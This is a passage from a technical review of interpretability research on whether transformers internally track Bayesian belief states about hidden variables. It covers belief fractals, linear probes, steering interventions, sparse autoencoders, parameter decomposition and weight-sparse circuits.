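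Even a very long run of ones cannot raise the probability of A above about 0.964, because the source may have switched just before the latest symbol. The lower limit is 0.036. After n symbols, this probability can take 2ⁿ values, and for this source those values come arbitrarily close to every number between the two limits as n grows.

More reliable symbols leave gaps between the reachable beliefs. If the probability of a one is 0.95 in A and 0.05 in B, the probability of A is at least 0.69 after a one and at most 0.31 after a zero. From the second symbol on, the upper group splits again. The probability of A after a one is between 0.69 and 0.91 if the symbol before it was a zero, and above 0.97 if that symbol was also a one. The groups keep splitting as the history gets longer, so the set of all reachable beliefs is a fractal, a shape made of smaller, distorted copies of itself.

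With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. Within this triangle, the reachable beliefs can form intricate fractals that are unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

### Finding the beliefs in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for one of these fractals in a four-layer transformer with 64 activations at each position. They trained it to predict the next letter from Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three letters. The source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

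They ran the trained network on every possible sequence of up to ten letters and calculated the ideal belief after each one. They then used linear regression to fit a linear map, called a linear probe, from the 64 activations to these beliefs. When they plotted the probe's outputs in the triangle, the points formed almost exactly the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce a good-looking picture from almost anything, so they ran several controls:

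- They randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its link to the letters. The probe then placed every sequence near the centre of the triangle.
- They fitted the probe on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%. The fractal was still there, with a similar error.
- They repeated the analysis on copies of the network saved during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the probe's error fell along with the network's prediction loss.

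These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation. In Mess3, each belief gives a different forecast for the next letter, so the belief can be calculated from the forecast. For instance, a belief of 80%, 10% and 10% gives a forecast of about 64%, 18% and 18%. A network trained to output these forecasts might therefore seem to contain beliefs even if it computed only the forecasts.

Shai and colleagues dealt with this by using a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, the forecast for the second is 50–50 whatever the first bit was, but a good predictor must remember the first bit to forecast the third. The source has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same next-bit forecast. The network trained on this source kept information that its next forecast did not need. Distances between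 the beliefs that the probe recovered matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31.

The probe recovered the beliefs about this second source only from the activations of all the layers together, not from the final layer or any other single layer. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that a network represents belief states only as far as they help prediction. The final layer has to encode only the next forecast, so earlier layers can drop distinctions that don't affect it.

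The theory is also weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network has to carry everything it will need later in its current state, so an optimal one must keep the equivalent of a belief state. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, and Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the same holds for transformers. They also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction of that source therefore doesn't require the linear form, which training happened to produce in these networks.

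Researchers must already know the source to fit the probe, because they need the correct belief for every sequence. They can use a good fit to confirm a model they already have, but not to discover one. Other models may also fit equally well. Suppose we replace state A in the two-state source with two identical copies, and the source picks one at random whenever it would enter or stay in A. The belief in each copy is always half the belief in A, so a probe that can recover the beliefs about the original two states can also recover the beliefs about all three states in the new model. Shai and colleagues assume that the relevant hidden states are those of the smallest model that generates the data.

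### How attention builds the beliefs

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, with each belief depending on the previous one. A transformer's attention layer instead takes a weighted sum, at each position, of vectors from the current and earlier positions all at once, and the weights cannot be negative. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a layer could approximate Bayesian updating, then checked whether trained one-layer transformers did it that way.

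They conclude that attention starts from the belief an observer would have before seeing any symbols, then adds a separate correction for each symbol, equal to how much that symbol alone would change the belief about the current state. In the two-state example, a one that has just arrived adds 0.30 to the probability of A. A one from the previous step adds 0.24, because the source may have switched states since. After a one and then a zero, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.30 = 0.44, close to the exact answer of 0.42. After two ones it is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, so another part of the network has to correct the result.

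In the transformers, the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the ideal beliefs but closely matched the sums of corrections, especially when the letters were only moderately informative. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which follows attention and processes each position separately, then stretched and compressed this fractal into the shape of the ideal beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues do not have a full description of how the MLP does this.

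The theory also predicted how the attention layer would weight earlier letters. If Mess3 moves to each of the other states with probability x, a letter's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. With x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, so a letter from five steps earlier has about 5% of the influence of the latest one. The trained network's attention weights followed this pattern and hardly depended on which letters had appeared. However, the vectors that represent letters at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction.

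When x is above 1/3, the factor becomes negative. At x = 0.5, the source never stays in the same state, so evidence that it is in state A now is evidence that it will not be in A at the next step. One attention head can't represent influence that keeps changing sign, because its weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head predicted worse on such sources and represented the belief fractal only partially. Transformers with two heads recovered the right geometry. One head handled letters an even number of steps back and the other handled letters an odd number of steps back, with vectors pointing in opposite directions.

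These results are stronger evidence than a successful probe, because Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention pattern from the source, and the trained network could have shown a different one. The results also show that a network can reach nearly correct beliefs without applying Bayes' rule step by step.

One could also describe such a network without mentioning beliefs. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a different three-state source and found that its attention fell mostly on a few recent symbols. Its output weights were almost identical to those of a simple formula that adds up a fixed score for each of the last eight symbols. This resembles the first half of Piotrowski and colleagues' account, which is also a sum over past symbols. If older symbols quickly stop affecting the best forecast, a predictor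 with a short window and a predictor with exact beliefs make nearly the same forecasts, so such a source is a poor test of which one a network has learned.

### A new source for every sequence

A network trained on one source can store that source's rules in its weights. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) prevents this by generating a new source for every training sequence. It calls its tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because each has an exact posterior to compare with the network's output.

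In one task, each sequence has its own hidden one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, too many for the network to have memorised. The network sees the input-output pairs one at a time. After twelve pairs, eight outputs remain, and an ideal Bayesian predictor gives each a probability of 1/8, so its prediction has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 3 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the ideal entropy to within 0.003 bits on average.

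Two different forecasts can have the same entropy. For example, a 90% chance of a one is as uncertain as a 90% chance of a zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the full forecasts, which was only about 0.001 bits.

A second task used hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence began with a description of its own transition and emission probabilities. The average entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. It rose to 0.013 bits on 30 symbols and 0.029 bits on 50, with no sudden jump after the twentieth symbol. Randomly renaming the hidden states did not change the error. A version trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits on 20 symbols but 1.79 bits on 50, so a network can almost match the ideal at the training length with a method that doesn't work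 on longer sequences.

The paper describes the network's prediction target in this task as the next symbol in one passage and as the hidden state in another. If the target was the hidden state, the network didn't have to discover the latent variable itself, and the result shows only that it can calculate a posterior over a variable it was trained to report.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four types of network. In a third task, which tested memory, the networks received pairs of items and then had to output the partner of one of them.

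| Network | Secret code: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model: entropy error (bits) | Recalling pairs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP only | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

The LSTM did well on the secret code, which only requires remembering which outputs have appeared, but no better than the MLP on hidden Markov models, where beliefs also have to change between symbols. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that different kinds of inference need different mechanisms. The finer rankings are less certain. The transformer in this comparison had about 650 times the error of the one in the main experiment, although the two were almost the same size, so training details must matter a great deal.

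Mamba's activations on the hidden Markov task formed five clusters, one for each state. But a linear probe for the entropy of the ideal posterior reached an R² of only 0.40 in the final layer, even though Mamba's forecasts were accurate. Entropy isn't a linear function of the posterior, so this probe could fail even on a network that represents the posterior well.

### Sources with independent parts

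The number of possible hidden states grows exponentially with the number of parts in a source. If each of five parts has three states, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief about all of them requires 242 numbers (the last follows because probabilities sum to one). If the parts are independent, one can keep a separate belief about each, which requires two numbers per part, or ten in total.

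*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which form a transformer learns. The experiment combined three Mess3 sources with two sources of another kind, whose states also take two numbers to describe. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. The network saw only these tokens, with no indication that each combined five outputs.

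Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, 11 were enough, close to the 10 that separate beliefs would need. Beliefs about all the combinations would have needed 135 dimensions to reach 95%. The main network had only 120 activations at each position, so it could not have used that many dimensions, but networks with 480 activations per position gave similar results.

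To test whether the beliefs were separate, the researchers varied the output of one part at a time and recorded which activations changed. By the end of training, each part mainly affected its own two dimensions, which were nearly at right angles to those of the other parts.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones. If a token is very surprising given what the observer believes about the first part, it was probably a random replacement, so the observer should also ignore what it seems to reveal about the second part. Ideal beliefs about the two parts are therefore no longer independent, and an observer who keeps them separate loses some accuracy.

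The transformers still learned roughly ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, no matter how many tokens were random. They later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better when the noise was high, but stayed close to ten throughout training when it was low. A network's implicit model can therefore be simpler than the source, at least for a while, even when the network has enough capacity to represent the source exactly.

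The 95% measure leaves some doubt about the low-noise networks, because they could represent the links between the parts in the remaining 5% of the variation. The experiment shows how the network organises the information it needs for its forecasts. Unlike the one with the three-bit source, it doesn't separate beliefs from forecasts, because in these sources the belief about each part can be calculated from the forecast for its next output.

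### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not tested whether their network used the beliefs they found in it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen ran that test on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They used a probe to change the activations to encode a different belief, then checked whether the network's forecast changed to match.

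Steering with the usual probe, fitted by ordinary regression, hardly changed the forecast. This probe recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but 91.5% of its squared weight was on a single direction in which the activations barely varied. In regression on independent directions, the weight on each direction is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance, so a direction that barely varies can get a very large weight from a tiny correlation. Steering with such a probe makes only a tiny change along that direction, which is enough to move the probe's output to the desired beliefs but hardly affects the forecast.

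Ridge regression penalises large weights and so avoids relying on such directions. Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and kept the one that worked best for steering. This probe recovered the beliefs less accurately than the ordinary probe, with a squared error about 42 times as large, but steering with it changed the network's forecasts mostly as it should. The difference between the actual and predicted forecasts was about a hundredth as large as with the ordinary probe.

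So the Mess3 network does contain something like a belief that affects its forecasts, but the almost perfect fractal came largely from directions the network doesn't use. The directions it does use give a visibly distorted fractal. Testing the ordinary probe on sequences left out of the fitting would not have revealed the problem, because it was the more accurate of the two probes on those sequences too.

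The successful intervention by Emneby and colleagues changed the activations just before the output layer, where a change can affect only the next forecast. In Mess3, beliefs and next-letter forecasts determine each other, so the intervention can't show whether the network uses a belief or just a forecast.

Another control is to probe an untrained network. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states and six symbols, in three versions that differed in how much the symbols revealed about the state. All the networks predicted almost as well as an ideal Bayesian predictor. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 in the easy, medium and hard versions. But probes on untrained transformers did about as well, and so did probes that saw only the last four symbols. The ideal beliefs for these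 sources depend mostly on recent symbols, and a transformer with random weights retains enough information about those symbols for a probe to reconstruct the beliefs.

Interventions gave more information than the probes. X sorted each trained network's activations into four clusters and matched them to the hidden states. Replacing an activation with another from the same cluster changed the forecast little, while replacing it with one from a different cluster changed it more. The difference between the two effects, measured as KL divergence, was 0.227 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. In the hard version, the symbols reveal so little that even an ideal observer is never close to certain about the state, so there is no reason to expect four distinct clusters. The tiny effect there therefore doesn't show that the network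 failed to represent beliefs about the state.

Pretrained language models can also contain information that they don't use. Dai and colleagues prompted twelve of these models with sequences from hidden Markov models. In the models they examined internally, a probe could recover information about the prediction algorithm from earlier layers, but later computation bypassed that information.

### A shared belief about a common cause

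Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested whether a network can apply a belief update in a situation where it has never had to make one. Their data came in groups of three tokens. One token, the parent, was plus or minus with equal probability. The other two, its children, each matched the parent's value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The three contexts shared no tokens, and the order within each group was random.

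When the children come first, a good predictor has to infer the parent from them. If each child matches the parent with probability 80%, then after one plus child the parent is plus with probability 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A second plus child raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, while a minus child brings the probability back to 50%. In one context, the researchers never trained the network to predict the parent after seeing both children. The network could get this case right only by carrying over what it had learned in the other two contexts.

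They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters. On the case left out of training, the networks' errors were about ten times their overall average but far below those of random guessing. Their estimates were right after one child, but after two matching children they moved in the right direction but not far enough.

The networks were small enough for Mohammadpour and Franke to trace how this worked. In all three contexts, plus and minus children moved the activations in opposite directions along a shared line, which the paper calls a belief coordinate. Attention averaged the tokens, so the position on this line reflected the direction of the evidence but not the number of children who provided it. One plus child and two plus children ended up at the same point, and a plus and a minus cancelled out.

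The number of children affected the forecast through a standard rescaling step near the end of the network. The activations also encoded which of the three tokens had appeared, using three vectors that summed to zero. The average of any two of these vectors is half as long as one of them, so the activation shrank when the network had seen two children. The rescaling step brings every activation to the same size, so it magnified the belief in these smaller activations. If the three vectors made up nearly all of the activation, the rescaling would double the log odds, as Bayes' rule requires for two matching children. In the context with the missing training, the activation shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains why the estimates fell short.

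They then changed the belief coordinate directly and measured the network's forecasts for the parent and the other child, either of which may be the next token after one child. If the network's probability for a plus parent rises to 90%, its probability that the other child is plus should rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The two forecasts changed together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. This is stronger evidence than Emneby and colleagues could get from Mess3, because a direction that only made the network more likely to output a plus parent would not have changed the forecast for the other child by the right amount.

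However, the parent wasn't fully hidden. It appeared as a token in every group, so the network was often trained to predict it directly. The data also can't establish that the parent causes the children, because a chain in which one child causes the parent and the parent causes the other child could give the same probabilities. Mohammadpour and Franke accept that their networks could not have learned the parent's exact causal role.

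### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

All the sources so far produce artificial symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) instead used a language model, Gemma-2-2B, as the source. As the model generated text, Jerpelea added one of eight fixed vectors to its activations at each token, which slightly changed the words it produced. Jerpelea took eight unrelated vectors from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. The hidden variable was the choice of vector. Its eight states formed a ring, and at each token it stayed in its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states.

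Jerpelea generated about 102 million tokens in this way and trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. An ideal observer that knows the rules of the ring and the probabilities Gemma assigns to each token under each of the eight vectors can use Bayes' rule to compute the exact posterior over the eight states at every token. Jerpelea could calculate this posterior because the program recomputed Gemma's activations from the visible text at every step, so earlier vectors could affect later tokens only through that text.

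A linear probe fitted to the new network's activations reproduced the ideal posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. The new network had no access to Gemma's probabilities, so one wouldn't expect it to match the ideal observer.

Jerpelea trained one control network on text that Gemma wrote without the added vectors. Its R² was low, though the probe still identified the state more often than chance, presumably because the features also occur in ordinary text. A second control network was trained on text written with the same eight vectors, but when the variable changed, it was equally likely to move to any of the other seven states. On text from the ring, this network reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Most of the main result therefore comes from recognising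 the eight states from the words. Only the difference between 0.41 and the main network's R² of 0.49 could come from learning how the states follow one another.

Jerpelea checked this by comparing the two networks only on the part of each document before the variable's first change, where knowledge of the ring should not help. They did equally well there, which supports the idea that the main network had learned something about the ring and used it to update its beliefs. But the study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show that the network used the beliefs found by the probe to predict words.

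Jerpelea also tested whether the network had arranged the states themselves in a ring. The average activations for each state formed a ring in the right order. However, activations just after a change may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea removed this effect by using only the tokens before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation, but a fitted circle still accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages.

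Eight states can form a ring in 2,520 orders. Jerpelea fitted a circle for each one, and the true order fitted best. For both control networks, the true order ranked near the middle. Unlike the probe for beliefs, this test could have revealed the order to a researcher who did not already know it. But that researcher would have needed to know that the states formed a ring and which state was active at each token, and Jerpelea knew both only from having planted the variable.

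## Weights and activations when the source is unknown

When a network is trained on real text, nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs, so researchers have no targets to fit a probe to. They have to infer the latent variables from the network itself, without a list of candidates.

Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a way to do this in *Why would belief states have a fractal structure* (2024), soon after Shai and colleagues found belief fractals in a small transformer. Each symbol updates the beliefs by its own fixed rule, so such a fractal consists of one distorted copy of itself for each symbol. Wentworth and Lorell suggested searching networks trained on real data for sets of activations with this property. The rules that map the whole set onto its copies would show how the network updates its beliefs, and so give clues about its latent variables.

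In principle, such a shape contains a lot of information about the source. For example, if the source has two hidden states and two symbols, someone who found both updating rules and knew which points stood for certainty could solve for the probability of each symbol in each state and the probabilities of switching states.

Wentworth and Lorell admitted that the gap between theory and practice looked large. Even in the small transformer, the fractal was so noisy that someone who wasn't expecting it might have missed it. A real language model has far more dimensions, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce 50,000 overlapping copies instead of three. One commenter also doubted that a network with limited capacity would track a full distribution, since it could save space by storing only the most likely value and a spread. Someone suggested in reply that networks would save space by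 exploiting independence between variables, as small transformers later did when trained on five-part sources.

### A search for belief triangles in Gemma

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a simpler shape in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with about 9 billion parameters. The triangle of beliefs about three states, and the tetrahedron for four, are both examples of a simplex. The search had three steps:

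1. **Find features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable in the text. Levinson used an existing autoencoder for layer 20 with 16,384 features, of which about 68 are active at a typical token.
2. **Group them.** Several features may share the job of representing one belief, each covering a different part of the triangle. Levinson therefore grouped features whose directions lie close to the same low-dimensional space.
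3. **Find corners.** For each group, an algorithm called AANet looked for a few extreme points such that every activation is roughly a weighted average of them. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so they have the form of probabilities.

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on a source with five independent parts, and found a separate group of features for each part. A linear fit from these groups to the true beliefs had an average R² of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. However, these figures come from the best of many settings, and someone who didn't know the true beliefs might not have been able to identify that setting.

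Levinson selected 13 candidate clusters in Gemma, each with 4 to 26 features. Eleven have three corners and two have four. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, described the text near each corner. The corners of one cluster seem to correspond to the first, second and third person, and those of another to instructions, promotional text and metadata.

A triangle doesn't have to represent beliefs. A model might have one feature for instructions, one for advertisements and one for metadata, and use only one of them at a time. Weighted averages of three corners would describe these activations well even if the model never represented uncertainty among the three. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. All the coordinates together should predict the next token better than the best single feature if the mixture is real, but no better if it is a tiling artifact.

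To test this, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most and predicted the log probability of each, once from the simplex coordinates and once from the best single feature. The coordinates predicted clearly better near the corners of the simplex in three clusters and in the interior in four. Five clusters showed this advantage in at least one of the two regions, and two showed it in both. Levinson also sorted features into clusters at random. Three of these random clusters passed the initial screening for shape, but none showed the advantage.

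This comparison is suggestive but has two weaknesses. If random clusters passed as often as the real ones, all three random clusters would still fail about 23% of the time. Also, describing a position in a triangle takes two independent numbers, and a single feature provides only one. A cluster that combined two unrelated properties of the text could therefore also pass. Levinson raises a similar possibility for the cluster with the strongest result, which has 26 features and at least one corner without a clear meaning.

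Levinson also pushed activations from one corner towards another and had a language model judge whether the resulting text matched the new corner's description. Eight clusters had clear enough corners for this test. The cluster for grammatical person scored highest, at 0.42. Most of the others scored about the same as the random clusters, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.36. The grammatical-person cluster was the only one that did well on both prediction and steering, but its coordinates predicted better than the best feature only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief would be uncertain, they predicted almost nothing.

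Levinson calls the results preliminary and says they do not confirm that the coordinates are probabilities of hidden states that the model tracks. Surface features that tend to occur together could produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need text with reliable labels for properties such as discourse role, and Levinson knows of no such data set.

One could also check how the coordinates move from one token to the next. If the state stays fixed and the words are independent given the state, Bayes' rule requires each word to multiply the odds between two states by the same factor every time. For example, if "my" raises the odds of first person over third from 1:1 to 3:1 in one passage, it should raise them from 2:1 to 6:1 in another. Levinson's tests examine one position at a time, so they don't address this. A cluster that passed this check would provide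 likelihood ratios for individual words, and its coordinates at the start of a text would be a candidate for the prior.

### Moving along an internal curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence, from interventions, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, though for variables they chose in advance. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. The model's forecasts also form a loop, because it gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the neighbouring days.

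They fitted a smooth curve through each loop. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 in a similar task about months. With straight-line distances between the activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

They then changed the model's activations step by step from those for one day to those for another. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the forecast moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. They also searched for activations that would move the forecast smoothly through the week, and the activations they found traced the same curve.

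The loop therefore affects what the model outputs, but it has a different meaning from a belief triangle. The midpoint of a triangle's side represents an observer undecided between two states, whereas the midpoint of the curve from Monday to Wednesday represents Tuesday. The loop shows which values the model treats as neighbours, but includes no prior and no rule for updating on evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, so the curve may describe the answer the model is about to give rather than a variable it uses to compute that answer.

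### Calculating averages from the weights

Other researchers start from the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety nonprofit, wants to estimate how often a network will behave in a given way without running it on sample inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, calls such methods "mechanistic". Under its working definition, a mechanistic method never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Such methods would help with rare histories, where log loss barely constrains the predictor.

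The simplest example is a single unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

The unit's outputs no longer follow a bell curve, so a calculation for a deep network has to track more than means and covariances. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) also estimate the higher cumulants of each layer's activations, which measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve. They use the weights to compute each layer's estimates from those of the previous layer, and the means at the last layer are the estimate of the network's expected output.

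They studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and proved that, when the desired error is small enough, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 units wide, using the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

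The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples takes about as much computation and would usually produce no such event.

The guarantees apply only to random weights, but training adds structure. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as part structure and part randomness, and think that identifying the structure will probably require access to the training process. ARC's overview gives a cryptographic reason for this. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible computation could tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. If someone scrambled a network this way, its weights would not help to distinguish between hidden models with the same forecasts. Ordinary training isn't designed to do this, but the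 possibility rules out an efficient method that works for every network. ARC also says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure in an estimate.

A further problem with text is that nobody has a formula for its distribution. ARC hopes to assume a family of distributions, fit its parameters to examples, and calculate from the fitted distribution.

Mechanistic estimation calculates statistics of a network's activations under a distribution of inputs that the researcher supplies. It doesn't produce a latent variable, a prior or a likelihood, but it might still help to test a proposed description of a network. If adding the description made the estimate of the network's loss more accurate, that would be evidence that the description had captured something real about the network.

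### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for structure in trained weights by writing them as a sum of components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed on any given input, and that each be as simple as possible. An earlier version from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, largely succeeded on toy networks but needed a lot of tuning.

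*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It decomposes all the weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Each component reads one direction in the activations and writes another. The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, of which about 205 are necessary at a typical token.

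A component counts as unnecessary at a given token only if it can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination with the other unnecessary components, without changing the model's forecasts. Without this rule, two components that cancel each other out could both seem unnecessary, because removing them together changes nothing. There are too many combinations to test, so the researchers tested random ones and others that an algorithm chose to do as much damage as possible. The decomposition passed this test only partly. The KL divergence from the original model's forecasts was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40 after 320 steps.

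Many of the components have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", another to words such as "there" that often come before "is", and several to the start of an emoticon. The researchers made the model favour surprised faces by changing the output of one of these emoticon components, though they say they picked this example because it looked easy.

They also drew graphs of how components influence one another, including one for how the model predicts the closing bracket in "< u , v >". The model predicts the bracket correctly with only 14 components switched on, but fails if the researchers also turn on some of the others in the most damaging way.

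These graphs describe the network's computation rather than a probabilistic model, although they resemble dependency graphs. In a Bayesian model of earthquakes, the arrows run from the earthquake to the sensors because the earthquake explains the readings, whereas in a network that detects earthquakes, influence runs from the readings to the conclusion. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that their graphs show how strongly one component affects another, but not what function connects them. The graph alone is therefore not enough to calculate the model's forecast.

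Another difficulty is that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways. For example, a layer that copies two numbers unchanged is the sum of one component that copies the first number and another that copies the second. It is also the sum of one component that preserves the numbers' average and another that preserves their difference.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use activations to choose between decompositions. They tie each component to a feature like those of a sparse autoencoder, so that the component is active only when the feature is. They tested this on one weight matrix in each of three language models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. To measure how coherent the components were, they showed a language model four examples that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of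 the time with their components and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the paper's approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues' comparison suggests it will need changes first.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made transformers easier to interpret by training them on Python code with nearly all their weights forced to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest networks. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of each network as they could without losing the ability to do the task. What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained of an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

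The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later layer attends to the mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as one in 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. People want a recovered model to support predictions like this about new inputs.

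The text determines both quote type and nesting depth, so an ideal observer would know their values with certainty. These circuits therefore offer little evidence about how a network represents a prior or weighs uncertain evidence.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the leading models. They have begun to train sparse networks alongside existing ordinary ones, and use maps to translate between their activations. In one test, they changed the sparse network's representation of the quote type and translated the change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to close the string with the other type of quote mark.

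In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how many single weights have a simple explanation. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the transformer's forecasts changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a rule only if it worked reliably on new text. By this standard, they could explain 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse transformers, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Each rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so even a full set of rules would not specify a Bayesian model.

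### Turning networks into programs

Program extraction aims to replace the whole network with readable code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud et al., 2024) did this for small recurrent networks trained on algorithmic tasks. When the data are discrete, such a network moves between a finite set of states, and lookup tables can describe the transitions. The method rewrites the states as integers or bits, searches for formulas that reproduce the tables, and outputs Python code. *Weights to Code* (2026) reports comparable results for transformers, but only for those with an architecture designed for extraction.

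Even if such a method worked perfectly on the network that Ortega and colleagues trained on coin flips, it would output only the coin-flip program. Someone would still have to work out the implicit prior from the formula.

Current language models can also work with weights directly. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to rewrite them, for example to reproduce a network's outputs using unfamiliar kinds of layers. Astra passed all 478 tests in which a program had written the original weights, including those where the program had shuffled and rescaled the network's units to hide the design. When the weights came from training, its success rate fell as the problems got harder. This suggests that a deliberate design is easier to recover from weights than whatever training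 produces. However, the tasks called for new weights, so the results don't show that Astra could describe a network's latent variables.

### How much a recovered model explains

The largest models in these studies have eight or nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and most of the work on them covers a single layer or weight matrix. No method yet takes a whole network and outputs a probabilistic model together with a measure of how much of the network's predictions that model explains.

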